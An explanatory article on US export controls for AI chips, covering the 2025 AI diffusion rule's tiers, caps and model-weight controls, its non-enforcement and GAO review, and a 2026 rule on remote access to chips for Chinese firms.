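# The US AI Diffusion Rule and the Division of the World into Rival AI Technology Spheres

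## AI chips and how US export law controls them

The AI diffusion rule was a US regulation on the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips abroad. The Commerce Department published it on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, under the title "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". It would have required licenses for such chips worldwide and capped how many most countries could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It repealed most of it through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls.

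The dispute over the rule is about who gets compute, the processing power that AI models run on. It is part of a larger dispute over whether countries will divide into American and Chinese technology spheres, each taking most of its chips, cloud services and models from one power and doing without the other's.

### What an AI chip does

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, stores the results of its training as a long list of numbers called weights. Large models have hundreds of billions or more. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies its input by the weights and adds up the results, layer after layer. Engineers call the basic step, D = A × B + C, a multiply-accumulate operation. An AI chip, such as the H100 from the American company Nvidia, does many thousands of these at once, far more than an ordinary processor, but is somewhat less flexible.

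Training a model means running huge amounts of text or other data through it and adjusting its weights after each batch. The diffusion rule would have controlled the weights of certain models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). An H100 can perform at most about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. One H100 running continuously at that speed would take about 1,600 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand would take about two months, and longer in practice because no training run keeps every chip at its peak.

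Answering one query with a finished AI model takes far less computation than training the model. But a popular service answers millions of people a day, so its operator also needs large data centers. In both training and running a model, the chips have to work as one machine, so the speed of their memory and of the links between them matters nearly as much as the speed of their arithmetic.

### Who makes the chips

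Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. AMD, also American, sells the closest equivalents. Google designs its own, and Huawei's Ascend is the main Chinese rival. Nvidia and AMD don't own chip factories. Their engineers lay out the circuits with software from American firms such as Cadence and Synopsys, then send the files to TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures nearly all the leading designs.

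TSMC in turn depends on machines it cannot build. The critical ones are for lithography, which uses light to project a circuit's pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells lithography machines that use it. Tokyo Electron in Japan and American firms such as Applied Materials supply much of the other equipment, which lays down and etches a chip's thin layers.

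A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside it and supply weights fast enough to keep it from idling. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of this memory. Server manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn and Quanta, then mount the finished chips in racks, and data center operators connect the racks. The Congressional Research Service lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta as the top operators worldwide. The first three rent out computing power as cloud services, so a company can train a model without owning any chips. Model developers are at the end of the chain. The leaders are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China.

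American firms dominate chip design, cloud services and AI models, but much of the manufacturing happens in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. A US law that applied only within the United States would not cover most of that manufacturing.

### How export law works

The legal basis for these controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act authorizes the president to regulate exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy, chiefly through the Commerce Department, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. The department keeps the Commerce Control List, a catalog of sensitive goods, software and technology, and can require a license to export a listed item, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a country.

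Whether the sale of an item on the list needs a license depends on the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS maintains a separate register of recipients of particular concern, the Entity List, which has included Huawei since the first Trump administration.

BIS sorts destination countries into lettered groups. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain allies and partners. Group D contains countries of concern. D:1 covers those listed for general national security reasons, D:4 those listed for missile technology, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A country can belong to several groups. The chip rules treat Macau like a D:5 country.

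Since November 2023, the license requirement for AI chips has also depended on where the recipient's parent company is headquartered. An exporter needs a license to ship to a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary, just as it would to ship to Beijing. After the diffusion rule was abandoned, there was some doubt about whether this requirement still applied. BIS guidance of May 31, 2026 confirmed that it did, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

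BIS announces in advance how it will judge license applications. Under a presumption of approval, an exporter can expect a license unless something about the deal looks wrong. Under a presumption of denial, it can expect refusal, although BIS said in October 2023 that it may still approve individual cases. Case-by-case review lies between the two. The choice of review policy can matter more than the license requirement. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the license requirement for buyers in China but moved chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review, under a list of conditions. BIS still presumes denial for a Chinese company's subsidiaries outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, so a Chinese firm may now have a better chance of getting American chips at home than abroad.

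A license exception lets any exporter that meets set conditions ship without applying for a license. Exceptions vary by country group. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), an April 2024 rule, exporters may send certain less powerful chips to China after notifying BIS. They may send the same chips without notice to countries in groups D:1 or D:4 that are not under an arms embargo. Under the validated end user program, BIS vets a buyer once, and suppliers can then ship it specified items without a license for each delivery. BIS created the program in 2007 for buyers in China and opened it to data centers around the world in October 2024.

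#### The foreign direct product rule

Most AI chips reach their buyers without entering the United States. The US government claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which is a set of related rules. According to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), US export regulations apply to certain foreign-made goods if their makers used US technology, software or tools. Each rule covers particular items when they are intended for particular destinations, users or uses. For example, if TSMC uses American equipment to make a powerful AI chip in Taiwan for a customer in Shenzhen, the shipment needs a US license even though the seller and buyer are both outside the United States.

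BIS used this power against Huawei in 2020, when it extended the controls to any firm that made chips for Huawei with US technology, software or equipment. The power can also cover Chinese-designed chips. In May 2025 BIS judged that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of US controls, and warned that using them would also be a violation. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the version of the rule for AI chips now covers destinations worldwide, and BIS kept this coverage when it repealed most of the diffusion rule.

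The rule works because hardly any advanced chip factory can run without American tools. But it causes diplomatic friction by overriding the trade policy of friendly governments, so Washington has often preferred to negotiate. It negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with its own, and in December 2024 it exempted countries that did so from some of the new rules. Some in Washington want a harder line. Burnham (2026), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an advocacy think tank, objects that ASML has continued to service installed machines and that Tokyo Electron has continued to sell key inputs to Chinese firms. He suggests raising the possibility of using the rule against such sales.

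### How the rules measure a chip

To control "advanced" chips, BIS needs a number that separates them from the rest. Since October 2023 the main one has been total processing performance (TPP), which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because manufacturers count each of these as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the bit length evens out the difference. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion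 at 16 bits. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. Manufacturers also advertise faster speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, but the formula uses only the ordinary "dense" speed.

The H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800, which is more than three times the 4,800 threshold for the strictest control. TPP can also be added up across chips, and later rules use it to measure whole data centers.

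A limit on TPP alone would invite an obvious workaround: buy a larger number of smaller chips and link them. BIS therefore added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

The applicable area counts only logic circuits that use modern three-dimensional transistors. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 falls under the strictest control if its density is at least 5.92, which means a die of about 270 square millimeters or less. The H100, with a die of 814 square millimeters, has a density of about 19. A looser tier covers data center chips with either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, such as those in gaming computers, fall outside both tiers if their TPP is below 4,800.

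Chip designers can respond to any such threshold by building chips that fall just below it. The original control of October 2022 depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. After BIS switched to TPP and density, Nvidia brought out the H20, which has fewer processing cores than the H100 but fast memory, so it is better suited to serving models than its TPP suggests. The January 2026 policy limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP, which it caps at 21,000. Each measure has covered the previous round of chips, but TPP still measures only peak arithmetic performance, which is an imperfect guide to what a chip can do for an AI developer.

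### The controls of 2022 to 2024

BIS built the system in three main steps. In October 2022 it restricted the export to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and the equipment to make them, with two new foreign direct product rules covering items made abroad. In October 2023 it introduced TPP and performance density, and extended the chip license requirement, which had applied to China and Macau, to all countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 except those also in A:5 or A:6. The extension brought in countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and was meant to hinder diversion, the movement of controlled chips to buyers not allowed to have them. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls, wrote new foreign direct product rules for that equipment, and put 140 Chinese and China-linked entities on the Entity List.

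China was the target throughout, and even there the controls had gaps: US firms still exported $4.2 billion of chipmaking equipment to China in 2024, the Congressional Research Service reports. Other countries came in only as possible routes to China. At the end of 2024 the position for data center chips was this:

| Destination | Most powerful chips (such as the H100) | Less powerful controlled chips |
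|---|---|---|
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | License, presumption of denial | License exception, with notice to BIS |
| Other countries in D:1 or D:4, unless in A:5 or A:6 | License, presumption of approval | License exception, no notice |
| Rest of the world | No license | No license |

The terms in the first row applied to buyers headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever they were located. The Entity List and other sanctions could block a sale anywhere.

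Exporters could send H100s to most of the world, including Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, in any quantity and without a license, as long as the recipient was not a Chinese company or otherwise barred. BIS had noted in 2023 that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China, and it had asked cloud providers for comments on whether they should have to identify their customers. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates needed licenses, but the published rules did not cap how many chips they could receive. The questions of who besides China's rivals and allies should be able to buy the chips, how many, and with what safeguards remained open until January 2025, when BIS set out to regulate the spread of large chip clusters worldwide.

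## What the diffusion rule would have done

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended chip controls aimed at China to the whole world. The rule required a license to send the most powerful AI chips to any country, but BIS waived the requirement for most sales to close allies, kept its presumption of denial for arms-embargoed countries and Macau, and set quantity limits for everyone else. It also created a control on AI models themselves. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) notes that the rule covered who could import the chips and how many, where buyers could install them, and how they had to secure them.

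The rule formally took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply, and until January 2026 for some of the security conditions. The Trump administration dropped it shortly before the May deadline, so no exporter had to obtain one of the new licenses.

### BIS's reasoning

The earlier controls were meant to keep even small numbers of chips from foreign military and intelligence services, above all China's. For the diffusion rule, BIS and other agencies studied what would happen if large clusters of chips, and the models trained on them, spread around the world. Training the most advanced models takes large clusters, and leading developers were increasing the computing power they used several-fold each year. BIS concluded that it could slow the spread of such models by controlling where large clusters went.

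BIS feared that advanced models would help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also pointed again to Chinese companies' purchases through foreign subsidiaries. It thought some risk of theft or diversion remained even with a trustworthy buyer in an allied country. BIS worried more about model weights than chips, because a thief can copy weights and instantly send them anywhere.

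BIS also saw reasons to keep allowing exports. Foreign companies might find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and US developers might need data centers abroad to keep their lead. As a compromise, BIS set the limits for approved foreign operators about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the clusters it expected leading developers to need. The delay would give governments and companies time to study the risks of each generation and develop safeguards. In the meantime, people in most of the world could keep using American models through applications and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software send queries to a model. BIS placed no new restrictions on either.

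Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said in BIS's press release of January 13, 2025, that the rule also aimed to keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. This aim went beyond preventing diversion, so even a Brazilian company with no Chinese customers and excellent security would have faced limits on how much it could build.

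### Who needed a license

The worldwide license requirement applied to chips under the strictest existing control, such as the H100. Weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20 did not count toward any cap. BIS also let exporters ship chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as those in gaming computers, without a license, except to arms-embargoed countries, Macau, and companies headquartered in any of these places.

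The rule named 18 allies and partners whose companies could generally keep buying without a license. Twelve are in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Spain and Italy. The other six are Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said it had chosen places whose governments had acted to prevent diversion and whose firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. It did not explain how it had judged particular countries against these criteria.

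To use the exception, a buyer had to be located in one of these countries, and both the buyer and its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in one of them or in the United States. An Indian company's data center in Germany would have needed a license, although BIS would have presumed approval. Buyers also had to sign a one-time certification promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group without BIS's permission, and not to rent them to such companies for training models above the rule's threshold for model weights. If a buyer's orders reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification.

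Every country not on this list fell into the middle tier, except Macau and the countries under an arms embargo. The middle tier included India, Brazil, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and Poland. Commentators soon adopted the word "tier", which the rule itself does not use. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, uses Tier 1 for the allies, Tier 2 for the middle group and Tier 3 for the arms-embargoed countries and Macau.

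BIS made a separate exception for manufacturing because many firms that assemble servers have factories in middle-tier countries. Private companies there could receive chips without a license in order to develop, produce or store AI hardware, as long as the products were for customers outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. They could not use the chips to train models.

### How many chips a middle-tier country could buy

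BIS expressed its quantity limits in TPP. Dividing by the H100's TPP of about 15,800 turns them into numbers of chips.

The smallest limit was for buyers without a license, who could each receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. That would be a large cluster for a university or a mid-sized company, but even at peak speed it would take almost a year to perform 10²⁶ operations. BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The exporter had to ship to the buyer without a distributor and send BIS the buyer's signed statement that it was within the limit.

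Larger orders needed a license and counted toward a national cap. For 2025 through 2027, the cap was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its cap and refuse licenses after that. Chips exported before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting. If a government gave Washington satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips, BIS could raise the country's cap by up to 100%, to about 100,000 H100s. No country had qualified for this increase when BIS published the rule.

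Companies that wanted to build more could apply to become national validated end users, a new category in the existing validated end user program. Each approval covered one country. An approved company could have up to 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) installed in that country in the first quarter of 2025. The limit was to rise by about 20,000 H100s a quarter until early 2026 and by about 50,000 a quarter after that, reaching 5.064 billion TPP (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027.

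| Limit | TPP | In H100s | In B300s | Counted toward the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer without a license, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 450 | No |
| One country, through 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 13,000 | Yes |
| One country with government assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 26,000 | Yes |
| One national operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 11,000 | No |
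| One national operator in one country, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 | 84,000 | No |

The cap of 50,000 H100s limited what buyers in a country could get without passing BIS's vetting, apart from small orders, but it did not limit the country's total computing power (last column of the table). BIS's question-and-answer page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, gives the example of a company that starts out buying chips under license, which uses up part of the host country's cap. Once the company becomes a national validated end user, it gets its own allowance, and its new chips no longer count toward the cap. BIS set no limit on the number of such operators in a country. Three of them, each at the 2027 limit, could have had 960,000 H100s between them, in addition to the 50,000 under the cap.

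The B300 column shows that a fixed TPP cap allows fewer chips as chips get faster. The B300, an Nvidia chip on sale in 2026, performs up to about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. A country could therefore have bought only about 13,000 of them. A country that filled its cap with B300s would have had the same total TPP as one that filled it with H100s, but about a third less 8-bit computing power. This is because the formula uses whichever bit length gives the highest TPP, and the B300 is especially fast at 4 bits but only about two and a half times as fast as an H100 at 8 bits. Capped countries would also have fallen further behind each year, because the country cap stayed the same through 2027 while leading developers built larger clusters.

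A company that received a country's whole allowance of 50,000 H100s would have had enough hardware to train a model above BIS's own threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The chips could perform that many operations in about 12 days at peak speed, or in a month or two at realistic speeds. BIS said that the country cap would let companies develop any model short of the frontier, but the cap only limited how far such a company could go beyond the threshold and how many companies in the country could try to pass it.

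### A US cloud company in a middle-tier country

Suppose a US cloud company owns chips with the computing power of one million H100s and wants to install 60,000 more in a new data center in Malaysia. Under ordinary licenses, the project would exceed Malaysia's cap. The company's practical option would be to become a universal validated end user, a status open to companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 allied countries. One authorization would let it build anywhere except in the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, without counting against any host country's cap.

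BIS intended to decide on complete applications within 30 days. The company would then have to give notice 180 days before the first chips went to the new site. It would also have to keep its worldwide computing power within three limits:

- At most 25% could be outside the United States and the allied countries.
- At most 7% could be in any one country outside that group.
- At least 50% had to be in the United States. This applied only to US companies.

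With computing power equal to about a million H100s, the company could install roughly 250,000 across the middle tier, including up to 70,000 in Malaysia, so the project would fit within the limits. To install 100,000 in Malaysia, it would first have to expand its worldwide total to about 1.43 million. To use its full 25% allowance, it would have to spread the chips over at least four middle-tier countries.

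The percentages favored the largest companies. A cloud firm with 100,000 H100s could have put only 7,000 in Malaysia as a universal operator. It could instead have applied for national status, which BIS offered, "with certain limitations", to companies headquartered outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. National status would have set a fixed limit of 40,000 H100s in early 2025, with increases later, but the firm would have needed a separate authorization for each country and had to give BIS lists of its customers.

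Once the Malaysian data center was running, the company could have used it to answer queries and rented it to customers to run models. It could also have adjusted an existing advanced model there, using up to 25% as much computing as the original training. It could not have trained a new closed model above the 10²⁶ threshold there without permission. Nor could it have rented out chips anywhere, even in the United States, for a company from outside the allied group to train such a model, though the rule did not restrict remote access for smaller training runs.

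The security conditions required data centers to meet the standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data. Server rooms could have no windows, and each site needed either roving guards around the clock or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Operators had to check whether staff had worked for the Chinese government or military, and report on their chips twice a year. They had to store controlled model weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave them, to prevent anyone from slowly copying a model out. A company applying for national status had to explain how it would prove that its chips were still in the approved country, for example by measuring how long signals took to travel to nearby secure servers.

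Approved operators, both national and universal, also had to show that they no longer depended on advanced AI chips or certain networking equipment made by companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. An Emirati or Indonesian operator could not have kept its status while building with both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's comparable ones. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes the rule as an attempt to set the export and security terms of the AI market, and this condition fits that description best. It did not apply to buyers who stayed within the ordinary caps.

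### The control on model weights

BIS also required a license to export the weights of closed models, those with unpublished weights, if training had taken 10²⁶ operations or more. It used training compute as a proxy for capability and said it would consider better measures as they became available. BIS judged that models at or above this threshold would make it significantly easier to do serious harm. It did not control models below the threshold because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

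The rule included a method for counting. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as data passes forward through the model, and about twice as many operations when the training program works backward to adjust the weights. That makes six operations per parameter for each piece of training data:

Training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pieces of data, which for a language model are tokens (fragments of words). A model with one trillion parameters would reach 10²⁶ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Developers also had to count later rounds of training. If more than a tenth of the training used data generated by another unpublished model, they had to include the operations that went into that model.

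Companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country could have received controlled weights without a license, even at their sites in middle-tier countries, if those sites met the main security conditions. BIS would have reviewed license applications for companies headquartered elsewhere with a presumption of denial. A US developer could have run its best model in its own data center in Brazil and sold access to Brazilian customers, but it could not have given the weights to a Brazilian company without a license. A new foreign direct product rule would have extended the control to models trained abroad on chips subject to US controls, so a French developer that used Nvidia chips would also have needed a US license to send controlled weights to that company.

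BIS exempted open-weight models entirely. It said these models let small companies and independent researchers build useful products, study AI risks and develop defenses, and that for now these benefits outweighed the dangers. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it considered the best open-weight models weaker than the best closed ones.

This exemption affected closed models too. BIS did not control a closed model trained with less computing than a developer using the best published methods would need to match the most capable open-weight model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download. If anyone, including a Chinese company, released a sufficiently powerful open-weight model, the threshold for control would rise above 10²⁶. In effect, the rule protected only the lead that closed models had over open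 ones, which depended partly on developers outside US control.

### Disputed drafting choices

The list of allies caused immediate friction. The European Commission publicly objected that it included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members. The other 17, among them Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states, were in the middle tier. Although the EU is a single market, a German company could have bought chips for a site in Munich without a license but would have needed one for a site in Warsaw if the order exceeded the small-order allowance. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were also in the middle tier. BIS published no evidence that diversion was more likely from Portugal than from Spain.

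The cap was also the same for every middle-tier country. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same default allowance as Malta, with about half a million. Governments could negotiate for more, but *Computational Resource Control*, an analysis from the Indian defense institute MP-IDSA, explains that the result would depend on how closely they aligned their security and export controls with those of the United States. *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), from the research firm Rhodium Group, objects that the rule gave middle-tier countries no way to graduate to the allied group, so a country could double its cap but would still have one. Rhodium Group also points out that such a country could get around the cap by working with approved US cloud companies. This would have given it more computing power, but in American-owned data centers.

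Some of the rule's wording was inconsistent. One paragraph made national status conditional on an arrangement between the operator's government and Washington, while another said only that the United States might seek assurances first. The treatment of US companies without universal status was also unclear. Under one provision, BIS would presume approval for any company headquartered in the United States or an allied country, wherever it was building, but the next provision applied the country cap to all exports to a middle-tier country. For modified open-weight models, one of the limits on additional training was 2 × 10²⁵ operations in the introduction and 2.5 × 10²⁵ in the binding text. BIS had issued the rule without first publishing a draft for comment. It invited comments afterward, until May 15, 2025, the day companies were to start complying.

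## How the rule was dropped and what replaced it

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind and replace the rule, and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. Formal repeal came 18 months later, on November 19, 2026. Until then, the worldwide license requirement, the country caps and the control on model weights stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US agency rules, although BIS never applied them.

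### Eighteen months of non-enforcement

An agency can remove a rule from the Code only by publishing a second rule that removes it. In a press release, it can only tell companies how it plans to use its enforcement powers. Suppose an exporter wanted to send 5,000 H100s to a Polish company in the fall of 2025. The published regulations required a license, because the order far exceeded the roughly 1,700 H100s a year that the diffusion rule allowed a buyer without one. But BIS had announced that it would not enforce the requirement, and the exporter could rely on that announcement to ship without a license.

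This returned most countries to the rules in place at the end of 2024. Companies in Poland, India, Malaysia and Brazil could buy any number of AI chips without a US license. Buyers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates still needed licenses, as they had since 2023. License applications for buyers in China still faced a presumption of denial until BIS relaxed it for some chips in January 2026.

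The details were less clear, because the diffusion rule had rewritten older provisions as well as adding new ones. Some parts had only made existing BIS guidance binding, and according to Morrison Foerster, companies could not tell whether those parts were still valid. The firm adds that BIS dropped the rule amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, before it had decided what form the replacement would take.

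### A draft replacement, withdrawn after two weeks

A draft replacement reached the White House on February 26, 2026, for the review that significant rules undergo before publication. According to news reports, larger purchases would have faced stricter conditions, with thresholds at about 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips. The largest purchases would have required assurances from the buyer's government and investment in US data centers.

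Parts of the draft resembled the diffusion rule, which had also treated small orders leniently and had offered a higher cap, of about 100,000 H100s, to countries whose governments gave assurances. The investment condition was new. A government or company could earn a larger allowance under the diffusion rule by protecting its chips well, but the draft would also have required it to invest in the United States.

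The two sets of numbers are hard to compare because the diffusion rule's caps were in TPP and the reports gave numbers of chips. A hundred thousand H100s have a combined TPP of about 1.58 billion, while the same number of B300s have 6 billion. If the steps referred to current chips, the draft was much more generous than it looks next to the old caps.

The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on March 13, leaving BIS with a published rule that it did not enforce and no replacement.

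### GAO's decision on the announcement

On May 12, 2026, GAO, Congress's audit office, held that Commerce's announcement that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and that Commerce should have sent it to Congress. The 1996 law requires an agency to submit each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress can then overturn the rule through a fast-track procedure.

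It may seem odd to call a promise not to apply a rule a rule. The conclusion follows from the act's definition, which is very broad. It covers agency statements that have future effect and are designed to implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy. The act makes three exceptions:

- statements that apply only to particular parties
- statements about an agency's own management or personnel
- statements about agency organization or procedure that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders

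The May 2025 announcement set a policy for future exports of AI chips by any company. Its instruction to BIS's own staff might suggest the second or third exception, but the announcement also relieved exporters of a license requirement, which plainly affects outsiders. Under a definition like this, it does not matter that Commerce used a press release instead of a Federal Register notice.

Congress has exempted export controls from the usual duty to publish a draft and invite comments before a rule takes effect, so BIS could issue the diffusion rule without a public draft. GAO's holding implies that the exemption does not cover the separate duty to report to Congress.

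GAO decided only whether the announcement was a rule. It did not decide whether Commerce had the power to suspend the diffusion rule in this way, or whether the rule still bound exporters while it remained in the Code. The decision did not bring the diffusion rule back into force, because GAO cannot cancel an agency's action and the Congressional Review Act keeps most disputes about compliance with its requirements out of court. Congress could have voted to disapprove the announcement, but President Trump could have vetoed the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

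Exporters therefore continued to rely on BIS's public assurances. The risk was probably small, since few officials would want to prosecute a company for doing what the government had publicly said it could do. Still, a later administration might have interpreted the published text differently, and only a formal repeal could settle the matter for future shipments.

### Chinese companies outside China

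On May 31, 2026, BIS cleared up one of the other doubts, which was whether the 2023 license requirement still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The diffusion rule required a license for every destination, so both requirements covered a subsidiary in Singapore, for example. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, a seller could argue that no license requirement covered the subsidiary.

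In its guidance, BIS rejected that argument, saying the 2023 requirement had applied throughout. CM Trade Law attributes the ambiguity to how BIS rolled back the diffusion rule.

The guidance covered the delivery of chips but did not stop the same subsidiary from renting them. BIS had said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that export regulations did not apply to computing capacity supplied over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of software. A company in the United States that let a foreign customer use a program on its server was not exporting the program as long as the customer could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

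This reasoning is reasonable for ordinary software, but it had a large consequence for AI chips. A Beijing company that could not buy 5,000 H100s for its Singapore office could rent 5,000 from a Singaporean operator, train a model on them over the network, and transfer the trained weights to China, all without the chips changing owners.

BIS had made one qualification in guidance published on the same day as the May 2025 press release. A company supplying chips to a cloud provider might need a license if it knew that the provider would use them to train models for Chinese customers, and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The qualification did not cover commercial AI development, which accounted for most of the renting.

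### How the government issued the November 2026 rule

BIS released the long-delayed replacement on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is 132 pages long (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Like the diffusion rule, it is an interim final rule, so it took effect before BIS considered comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

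US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia's chips to China. Morrison Foerster mentions that diversion was drawing general attention at the time, and that Congress was predicted to scrutinize the administration's record on it.

The rule's authorship was also unusual, because BIS normally writes its own rules. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security policy staff, had directed and written this one. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS gave no reason for the arrangement in its announcement. It will still have to process the license applications and answer companies' questions about the text.

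The rule barely mentions artificial intelligence. A footnote explains that, under Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", US agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is therefore an AI chip. The term does not carry the older meaning of "superintelligence", a machine far more capable than any human.

### The license for rented computing power

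The main new control requires a license to supply AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data center will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The same applies if only the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered there. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which equals roughly 760 H100s (about 95 standard eight-chip servers) or 200 B300s.

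BIS calls this a logical extension of the existing controls. It attached the license requirement to the chips, at the point when someone ships them or changes what they are for, rather than declaring cloud computing an export. Wiley therefore describes the old position on cloud services as materially narrower, though not entirely overturned.

Selling 2,000 H100s to a data center operator in Norway, a close US ally, would normally require no license. But if the operator has told its supplier that a Beijing developer will rent 1,000 of the chips, the supplier must get a license before shipping, because 1,000 H100s come to about 15.8 million TPP. If the operator signs up the Beijing customer only after the chips have arrived, the operator must get the license instead, because the regulations treat the new use as a transfer within Norway. This applies even to an owner who had no part in the original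 sale.

The supplier's duty depends on what it knows at the time of the sale. US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability. Officials can infer that awareness from a company's willful avoidance of the facts, so a supplier cannot protect itself by declining to ask who the customers are. BIS also expects data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers, so a developer with a Cayman Islands address and a parent in Shenzhen counts as Chinese.

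Under many US export controls, a foreign-made product is exempt if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. BIS did not allow this exemption here, so a controlled American item remains under the new control even after a foreign manufacturer has built it into a larger system. The control covers the chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

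#### Linked data centers

BIS counts "linked data centers" together so that an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading one customer over several buildings. These are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one unit. For example, a Chinese developer that rents 500 H100s at each of two linked sites in Johor, Malaysia, has access to about 15.8 million TPP, so the control applies. If the sites were not linked, each would count separately at about 7.9 million TPP, and the control would not apply.

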